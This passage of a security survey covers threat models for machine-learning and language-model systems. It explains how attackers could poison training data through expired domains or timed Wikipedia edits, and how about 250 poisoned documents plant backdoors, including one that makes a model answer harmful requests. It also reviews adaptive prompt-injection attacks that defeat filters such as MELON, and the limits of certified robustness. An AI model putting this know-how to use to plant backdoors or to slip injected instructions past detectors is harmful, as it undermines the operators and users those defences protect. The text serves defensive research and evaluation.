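The reason is how these attacks search for the boundary. Suppose there are 1,000 small steps between a harmless image and a prohibited one, and the attacker wants to find the step at which the filter starts flagging images. The fastest method is to test the middle, discard half the range and repeat. This takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about five of them. Moving one step at a time from the harmless end takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. Moving in steps of 32 first and then in single steps takes at most about 63 queries, with two flagged. The same problem appears in an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without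 breaking, while breaking as few eggs as possible, which explains the paper's title.

The best method depends on how many extra ordinary queries the attacker would make to avoid one flag. With these numbers, moving one step at a time beats halving only if the attacker would make more than about 250. The two-stage method beats halving once the attacker would make more than about 18.

Debenedetti and colleagues guess that, for an attacker on a large social network, one flagged query is as bad as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. They infer this from published rules. Facebook, for example, let users put 1,000 photos in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

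They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images. For a typical image, the original RayS attack made 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. Their modified version made 311 queries, of which it flagged 79. If the site closes an account after seven flags, the original attack uses 25 accounts and the modified one uses 12. If it closes an account after one flag, they use 172 and 79.

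These savings may not make the attack practical. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. An operator might also notice a dozen accounts uploading versions of the same picture. Unflagged queries also add up. Some of the modified attacks made 350 to 1,420 times as many total queries as the originals, and *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. A threat model for such a system needs separate budgets for total and flagged queries, and it must specify whether attackers can replace a lost account with a fake one.

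### Training data that only looks closed

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents said that third parties couldn't access their training data. Yet about 42% of those respondents took at least 1% of that data from public sources. Anyone who can edit such a source can change the training data without access to the company's computers.

An attacker can also act through the base model. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a model that somebody else had trained, and whoever trained it had full control over its weights. A company may guard its own data carefully and still start from a model with a backdoor. Fine-tuning services, where a provider trains its model further on a customer's examples, are also exposed. The provider never reveals the weights, but a contractor who writes some of those examples can influence the customer's version of the model.

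*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could get chosen images into a public dataset. Large image datasets often contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Whoever trains a model on the dataset has to download the images, and by then some of the domain names have expired. Anybody can buy those domains and put new images at the old addresses. Anyone who then downloads the images for training gets the new ones instead of those the dataset's compilers saw.

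One of these datasets, LAION-400M, lists about 408 million images. In 2022, about 2.9 million of them (0.71%) were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images, for at most $60 a year.

To see what an attacker could do with such control, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, about 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong class 60% of the time. When the goal was to make a safety filter treat a chosen image as sexual, it worked more than 90% of the time. The 60-dollar purchase covers forty times as many images, but the attack can cost more than a fortieth of that price because the attacker can't change the captions and needs images that already have suitable ones. The researchers allowed up to 1,000 dollars for the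 domains in this experiment.

They also checked whether people still download these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each one, returned an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

The obvious defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and to discard every download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers warned their maintainers. It stops this attack but also throws away many harmless images, because websites routinely resize and re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

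An attacker may not need lasting control of a page. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles on a known schedule, and many language datasets use these snapshots. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. A vandal who edits the article just before that time gets the edit into the snapshot, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although bans and limits on the number of edits would lower that figure.

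### From a share to a count

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a share of the training data. If an attacker contributes $k$ documents with an average of $\ell$ tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and the whole dataset has $N$ tokens, the share is

$$\beta = \frac{k\ell}{N}.$$

If a poisoning attack needs a fixed share of the training data, the attacker needs more documents as the dataset grows, so models trained on more data would be harder to poison. Earlier work on language models assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. With documents of 1,680 tokens, that is about 7,100 documents for a dataset of 12 billion tokens and about 155,000 for one of 260 billion.

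Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training datasets grow. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more data for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

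The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by how improbable the model's text became after the trigger, using a scale called perplexity. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text, and the poisoned models ended up above 200.

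Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The backdoor made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse when the trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in the attack's success when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, without access to its weights.

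Given these results, a threat model should cover whether anyone can get a few hundred documents into the training data. A developer can't conclude that a model is safe just because no attacker controls 0.1% of the web. A bigger dataset doesn't help and may increase the risk, since it takes in more sources that strangers can write to.

The limit of about 9% from Kearns and colleagues still holds for a learner guaranteed to have an error of at most 10%. But that limit concerns the error over all inputs, and a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor with a tiny share of poisoned data, and an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal it.

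The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple backdoor. More complicated behaviour, such as getting an agent to misuse a tool in a particular situation, might take more. Souly and colleagues also placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German gradually weakened as training on clean data continued. If the backdoor survives, the attacker still has to get the trigger into a later input, or choose one that ordinary users will type.

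## What the attacker knows and whether the attack adapts

Two attackers with the same access can know different things. Anyone can write to the email agent's inbox, but someone who knows how its filter works can word a message to get past it. A threat model has to specify what the attacker knows separately from what they can access, and whether they can revise an attack that fails.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box attacks

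A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights and intermediate values, and can therefore calculate gradients. A black-box attacker sees only what the model returns. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers by whether they see a probability for every possible output or only the final text or label.

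All these terms describe knowledge of the model. An attacker may also know about

- the training data, which helps in building a similar model or, if the developer trained the model to resist certain attacks, in choosing a different kind of attack,
- the defence, meaning any filter, warning or extra training that the operator has added,
- the user's task, which matters for agents because a planted instruction that fits the task is easier to mistake for part of it.

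The label "black-box" can cover attackers with very different knowledge, because an attacker can know every rule of a filter without seeing any model weights. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls its attacks black-box but assumes that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can query an agent "as a black box" but knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules. The term "full knowledge" is no clearer. In *MINE* (2026), which presents a filter against prompt injection, it means knowing the filter's algorithm and settings.

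A usable description avoids the labels. For the email agent, it might read, "The attacker knows the filter's rules and roughly what users ask for, but not the weights, and learns after each attempt whether the agent sent the file."

### Kerckhoffs's argument

Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key should have to stay secret, also applies outside cryptography, because it rests on three general premises:

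1. Designs leak. Many people build, sell, maintain and use a system, and any of them can reveal how it works.
2. Nobody can measure how secret a design still is. An attacker who has worked out the rules has no reason to announce it.
3. A secret that is cheap to replace is better than an expensive one, because the operator can recover from a leak.

An operator should therefore keep only something small and replaceable secret, and judge the system as if the attacker knew the rest. Suppose that an attack succeeds at a rate $r_0$ when the attacker doesn't know the design and at a higher rate $r_1$ when they do. If the attacker knows the design with probability $s$, the overall rate is

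$$r = (1-s)\,r_0 + s\,r_1.$$

Since nobody can measure $s$, the operator can safely promise only $r_1$.

These premises fit learned models well. A company that hosts its own model may keep the weights secret for years, but many companies fine-tune a model someone else trained. If that base model is public, attackers can study it too. Keeping the weights secret also doesn't hide what a model does. An attacker who collects enough of its answers can train a copy, and the operator may see only ordinary use. A good cipher is safer in this respect, because an enemy who intercepts thousands of messages learns nothing useful about the key.

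A model's weights are a poor secret for a defense to rely on, because retraining after a leak is expensive and may not help. The new model may share many of the old one's weaknesses if it learns from the same data.

Some defences instead give the system a small secret that the operator can easily change. Data Sentinel, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the key is missing from the answer, the text has probably taken control of the detector, so the system flags the text. Nasr and colleagues wrote text that redirected the main model to a different task while the detector still repeated its key. The text did not have to contain the key, so changing the key would not obviously have helped. However, their attacker had the advantage of receiving a score during the search that reflected how likely the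 detector was to repeat the key.

The MELON defence runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with a hidden request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call must have come from the tools' output and not from the user, so MELON flags it. An attacker who knows this can add a condition to the planted text telling the model to ignore the planted instructions when summarising, so that the call appears only in the first run. The operator can reword the hidden request at any time, but the attack relies only on the request asking for a summary, which is part of MELON's design.

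Hiding a model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, also gives limited protection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) attacked four Gemini models with up to 150 queries per scenario. Hiding the reasoning raised the share of scenarios in which each model resisted from 9% to 11%, 68% to 70%, 61% to 73% and 92% to 100%.

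An operator can keep a filter's rules secret and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as any claim that the filter is secure is based on an attacker who knows them. Secrecy can help somewhat, as it made the attack on MELON less successful.

### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who can't inspect the target can develop an attack on a substitute, either a public model that does the same job or a copy trained on the target's answers. With access to the substitute's weights and no limit on queries, they try inputs until one works, then send it to the target. This succeeds when both models make the same mistake, which is more likely if they learned from similar data. Knowing the training data is therefore useful even to an attacker who can't change it.

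Zhang and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between web agents, which use screenshots to operate websites for a user. Their attack pages show a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice, such as one about an expired session, with a button that leads to a page or file the attacker controls. An attack succeeds if the agent types into a fake login form, grants a permission or downloads the file. The researchers tuned the pages on agents that used one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then showed a selection of them to agents that used two other models, without querying those agents first. The selected pages worked 97% to 98% of the time on the original agents and 84% to 95% of the time on the others.

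These figures probably overstate how much of the tuning carried over to the new agents. Untuned pages worked about 90% of the time on the undefended original agents, so the pop-ups may work on most web agents without tuning. The new agents also had the same defences as the original ones, so an attacker would need a copy of the target's defence to tune the pages against.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. Kurakin and colleagues report that prompt injections from a public competition, which people had written by hand against earlier models, succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But the researchers' direct attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence about what a tailored attack can do.

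### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack stays the same whatever defence it meets, while an adaptive attacker designs or optimises the attack against the particular defence. Running static attacks on a new system in effect tests whether they transfer, because the usual collections of these attacks consist of texts that once worked on older models.

Attackers can adapt by using knowledge of the defence, feedback from it, or both. The attacker in *MINE* knows that the filter removes passages that seem irrelevant, so it plants two passages on the document's own topic, one at each end, which gives it two chances to get past the filter. MINE kept the highest accuracy of any defence in this test, but a single attack designed by a defence's own developers is weak evidence of robustness. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition had only feedback. Nobody told them whether a defence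 was present, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

Research on image classifiers had already shown that static tests can mislead. In 2017, a year before their work with Athalye on obfuscated gradients, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks were often enough to break such defences. Automating these attacks takes little computation for images but much more for text, where a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. One standard gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token suffix. Because they lacked efficient and effective attacks, many developers of defences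 for language models tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed how much such tests had missed. All their attacks follow the same loop: propose some candidates, score them, keep the best and use those to propose the next ones. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the weights to decide which tokens to replace. The researchers consider these unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.
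- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks, and training adjusts its weights towards those that score well.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- More than 500 people competed for 20,000 dollars in prizes.

The twelve defences rely on carefully worded prompts, extra training on examples of attacks, separate detectors or hidden information. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

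The table shows some of the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while reading planted instructions. The static attack is a fixed template from the benchmark, and the adaptive one is the search attack. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and which is untrusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defences in the table are detectors.

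| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

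The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who used it to test a useless filter on that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the filter. A few defences helped GPT-5 Mini against the search attack. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget would overcome these defences too, but they didn't test this.

MetaSecAlign did well in static tests but failed against the search attack. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to ignore instructions in the text it processes, and reported that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded only 2% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran the static template, it succeeded 35% of the time on the ordinary Llama and 5% on MetaSecAlign, so the training had an effect. But the search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios on MetaSecAlign, compared with 100% on the ordinary model. Successful attacks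 took a median of 37 queries on MetaSecAlign and 14 on the ordinary model.

He and colleagues attribute failures like this to the narrow range of training examples. The model learns to resist the styles of injection it has seen, so an attacker can get past it by giving the same instruction in another style. Attackers commonly present the instruction as a step that the user's task requires.

Nasr and colleagues used a large computing budget to test whether an attacker can break a defence at all, not how hard that is. Their results therefore refute claims about how often an attacker with that budget succeeds. They don't refute claims that an attack takes at least a certain amount of effort, and some of the defences did increase the effort required. In one of the competition's scenarios, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. An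 attacker would then need nearly 30 times as many attempts on average, which matters if each attempt risks discovery.

The search needed few queries (medians of 13 to 110 in the scenarios where it succeeded), but it had access to the agent's response to each one. A stranger who emails the agent's user does not see these responses. But if the agent is a commercial product, the stranger can open an account and practise on their own copy.

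The study also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The attack could not have succeeded against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios, so the results are not evidence against them.

### Benchmarks that a simple filter can saturate

A benchmark is saturated when so many systems score nearly perfectly that it no longer separates good ones from better ones. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a study from the same month, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) showed that benchmarks for agents were saturated. They put a second language model between the agent and its tools as a filter. This filter receives the user's task and each tool result, and rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like a planted instruction. They did not train this filter or tune its prompt for particular benchmarks.

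They claim perfect security on four public benchmarks, but their detailed results include some successful attacks. With the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 0% of the time on AgentDojo and τ-bench, at most 0.3% on InjecAgent, and 16.33% on Agent Security Bench. They attribute the last figure to the benchmark's design, which forces the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counts any use of them, even a harmless one, as a successful attack. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the success rate fell from about 74% to 9%.

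Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks need stronger attacks. Many existing attacks ignore the context and rely on fixed phrases or formatting, which makes them easy to recognise. To test the filter harder, they attacked it in three stages on one part of AgentDojo. The benchmark's own attacks never succeeded. Seven templates that disguise the instruction as harmless metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model with information about the defence, which revised its attacks over ten rounds, brought the total to 30%.

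The same stages broke PromptArmor, another filter, in 75.5% of cases, although its published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.47%. The two filters differed much more than their static scores of 0% and 0.47% suggested. The 30% is only a lower bound.

Static tests are still useful for finding defences that fail even against old attacks, and for measuring false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) explicitly assume an attacker who gets no feedback and doesn't adapt. In their most striking result, a detector with a nearly perfect score on ordinary test data blocked about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts they had collected from public sources.

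### Defences tested adaptively in 2026

By 2026, more developers were testing against adaptive attackers, but the strength of those attackers varied widely. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much attacker strength matters. In each of their 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records blood pressure when the user asked to book a tutor. Sixteen attacking agents work in teams, share notes and have 320 queries in total.

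With 150 queries, three weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded at prompt injection against Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after the full 320. The other six models in the study resisted in only 1% to 10% of scenarios at the full budget. A tester with only the weaker attackers could have wrongly concluded that Argon was immune to prompt injection.

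Attackers also did better when they could learn from one scenario to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 34% of scenarios when the attackers had a fixed list of strategies, but in only 5% when they could add strategies that had worked. A test in which the attacker starts afresh in each scenario may therefore understate the threat from someone who attacks many users of the same product.

These results are for the models without Google's additional defences. The harmless goals probably also make the attack easier, because a model's ability to recognise dangerous actions doesn't help it resist. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, and they note that an attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence.

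In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adapting the attack made the greatest difference against SnapGuard, a defence that looks for attacks in screenshots. On agents that also read a page's code, attacks using fixed pages succeeded 15.9% of the time against SnapGuard. When attackers could revise each page for up to ten rounds, they succeeded 80.6% of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pages had come from a check on the image's complexity, and the attackers could change the background. Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, but most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages.

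The researchers then retrained one detector on their attack pages, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%. The detector also flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, depending on the type of agent. The success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the 0% appears to have been measured on those same fixed pages, and an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector might still get through.

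He et al. report the best figures for a defence that relies on the model's own judgement. They trained two small models to check, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against the other.

Those averages understate what an attacker with all six methods could do. The researchers tried each method on 40 scenarios, so 2.92% is seven successes in 240 trials, three of them from the best single attack. An attacker who tried every method would have succeeded in three to seven scenarios (7.5% to 17.5%), depending on how many of the successes overlap. The attacks may also have been weak. A search attack modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in only 57.5% of scenarios against the same model without the defence, even though the researchers had picked scenarios in which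 that model was already vulnerable. The original search succeeded in 75% to 100% of scenarios on undefended models.

An average over different kinds of attack can also hide weak spots. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests SkillSonar, a guard for agents that load add-on instructions called skills, against attackers who adapt to it. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%, but in its worst category the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%.

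Adaptive attacks sometimes fail. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attacker scored zero on every attempt for most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from. The developers claimed only that their defence resists static attacks, and did not count this result as evidence of robustness. They were right, because an attacker who starts with one partial success might have made progress.

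The clearest success came from a check outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. It is less clear how well code outside the model can control an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) proposed a test of such defences, including CaMeL, and noted that nobody yet knew whether they would withstand a strong attacker who optimises against them.

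## What the attacker may change in an input

An attacker who controls an input can rarely change it in any way they like. Someone pirating a boxing match has to keep the stream watchable, and a phishing page has to collect passwords. A threat model must therefore specify which altered inputs the attacker may submit.

### The norm ball

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, here colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual rule in research on image classifiers, that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, is one case of a general limit on the distance between an original $x$ and the altered version $x'$:

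$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The permitted inputs form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so for an image $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers also use $\ell_0$, which counts the changed values.

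None of these norms matches human perception well. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change when measured by any of them.

To score a classifier on an altered image, researchers need to know the correct label, and asking people to label every image is slow and expensive. Researchers adopted the norm ball because an altered image can keep the original's label if the change is small enough. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explains that $\varepsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing the true class. He calls it a common misconception that the changes are meant to be imperceptible.

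He favours $\ell_\infty$ for images because it separates noise from real changes of class. Among handwritten digits, excluding 1s, the closest pair of different digits in $\ell_2$ is a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 2.83. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is still plainly a 4, but its $\ell_2$ distance from the original is 4.8. In $\ell_\infty$, the noisy 4 is 0.3 from the original, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart.

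Goodfellow titled his slide on the subject "Norm Balls: A Toy Game". He says that the game is useful for basic research, like the fruit fly in biology, because it is clear and difficult, but that it does not model real security. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, add that the game's inventors hoped a solution would carry over to other problems. In practice, the best defences essentially optimised the score itself and did not seem to work under other threat models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on attacking and defending language models is making no progress, and that even the toy game remains largely unsolved.

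The usual score also averages over randomly drawn originals. An attacker who can choose the original needs only one that the classifier handles badly, and can then submit it repeatedly.

### From indistinguishable changes to unconstrained inputs

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by which inputs they may submit and looked for a real product or service that each kind would want to attack.

| Kind of input | Who picks the original | What the attacker has to preserve | Case |
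|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | chance | everything a person could notice | none found |
| Content-preserving change | chance | the content | illegal stream of a pay-per-view match |
| Non-suspicious input | the attacker | the look or sound of a genuine input | banned visitors who disguise themselves |
| Content-constrained input | the attacker | a message or a working payload | spam, malware |
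| Unconstrained input | the attacker | nothing | unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

The limits on what an attacker may change depend largely on who sees the input. Viewers of a pirated match are on the attacker's side, so they tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording filmed from a television. Someone who posts intimate pictures to humiliate a former partner has a neutral audience but must keep the victim recognisable. Banned visitors must get past guards who don't know their faces but are looking for anything odd.

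Another non-suspicious attack hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues concede that this example requires the extra assumptions that somebody is in the room listening and that the assistant does not confirm the command aloud.

They found no attacker who needed changes to be indistinguishable, though some would benefit from subtlety. A subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny. But if it fails, the attacker can try a more obvious change or start from a different original input.

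"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reviews the scenarios that other papers used to justify limiting the attacker to small changes, and finds that in most of them the attacker had a better option. An altered cheque might make a cash machine read a larger amount, but the bank would reverse the payment once a teller compared the amount with the picture of the cheque. Specially printed glasses might fool face recognition at a checkpoint, but a good prosthetic mask would fool the guard as well. A driver could defeat a traffic camera with a clear spray that overexposes the number plate, which works even when people read the photographs.

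This search dates from 2018 and can't rule out a case that nobody had thought of. Still, it shows that anyone who limits the attacker to indistinguishable changes should name an attacker who actually faces that limit.

A phishing page belongs in two rows of the table because it must both look like the bank's page and send the password to the phisher. A stranger can write almost anything in an email to an agent if the user never reads it.

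### A certificate and a sticker

Because a norm ball has an exact mathematical description, it is possible to prove that no attack inside it works. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that applies to any classifier $f$. The system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the input, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common class. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ returns this class for a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every altered input within an $\ell_2$ distance of

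$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The proof considers what happens to the noisy copies when the attacker moves the input by $\delta$. The whole cloud of copies moves by $\delta$ too, but it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$. With two classes, the top class loses probability fastest if the boundary of $f$ is flat and at right angles to the movement. Even then, its probability is still

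$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28.

Now suppose that someone puts a sticker on 5% of the picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, so the sticker covers about 7,526 of them. If it shifts each one by 0.5, the altered image lies at a distance of

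$$\sqrt{7526 \times 0.5^2} \approx 43,$$

about 68 times the certified radius. The certificate is true, but it doesn't cover the sticker. Within the radius, an attacker could shift one value by 0.5 but not two. Spread over the sticker's whole area, the permitted change is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness.

The certificate also doesn't imply that the sticker works. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ would give a different answer. Another classifier with those probabilities might resist the sticker, so somebody has to test the sticker on the actual classifier.

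Adding more noise can't close the gap. The system has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, and even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is only 0.99993. That gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$, so a radius of 43 would require $\sigma$ to exceed 11. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the picture unrecognisable.

Even much weaker noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with one classifier and for 12% at a radius of 3 with another. Without an attack, the first classifier was 67% accurate and the second 44%. An attacker who can choose the photograph could also start with one of the 51% that had no certificate at the smaller radius.

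### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Even inside the ball, a certificate rules out only a change in the predicted label, whereas operators worry about a wrong label. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. It points out that the radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, and that the prediction itself may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered an image so that the classifier gets it wrong, the wrong answer can also receive a certificate. A classifier that gives every input the same class would receive a certificate everywhere and be useless.

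A certificate in one norm also shrinks when the attacker works in another. For an input with $d$ values, an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ guarantees only an $\ell_\infty$ radius of

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

In the example above, that is $0.64/388$, or about 0.0017, which is less than half a step of brightness. The certificate does not cover an attacker who changes every value by one step, and image benchmarks commonly allow eight steps.

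Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that a limited guarantee is still better than none. They answer that people will take the word "guarantee" literally and neglect other precautions, but they offer no measurements to support this prediction. Their mathematical points don't depend on it. They also warn that certificates help attackers by showing where not to search, so an operator should not show them to strangers.

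Work in 2026 has made certificates faster to compute or more certain, but they still depend on distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up smoothing but describes its $\ell_\infty$ radii as inherently small because of theoretical limits. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids random sampling by bounding how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. It objects that, with smoothing, a small share of certificates, typically below 0.1%, may be false and each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the model.

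*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) models a real attacker more closely by allowing changes only to a named subset of network traffic features. The attacker may shift each of these features by up to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30, which is an $\ell_\infty$ budget, but the certificate is measured in $\ell_2$. In a made-up example, an attacker who shifts nine features by 0.15 each moves the input an $\ell_2$ distance of $0.15\sqrt{9} = 0.45$, which a certificate with a radius of 0.3 would not cover. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and warns against reading its certificate as a guarantee for the whole budget.

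### Changes that keep a program working

Limiting the distance between the original input and the altered one does not suit software, because a malware author can rewrite most of a program as long as it still does its damage, while changing one byte may stop it from running. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the actual programs or pages, from the feature space, which contains the numbers that a classifier computes from them. An attacker working in feature space may find numbers that fool the classifier, but then needs a working program that produces those numbers, and there is usually no formula for converting the numbers back into a program.

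They describe the attacker's limits in the problem space with four constraints:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did.
- Plausibility means that it looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives ordinary cleaning steps, such as the removal of unused code.

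For an original object $z$, the attacker class is then

$$\{\,T(z) : T \in \mathcal{T},\ T(z)\text{ works, looks genuine and survives preprocessing}\,\},$$

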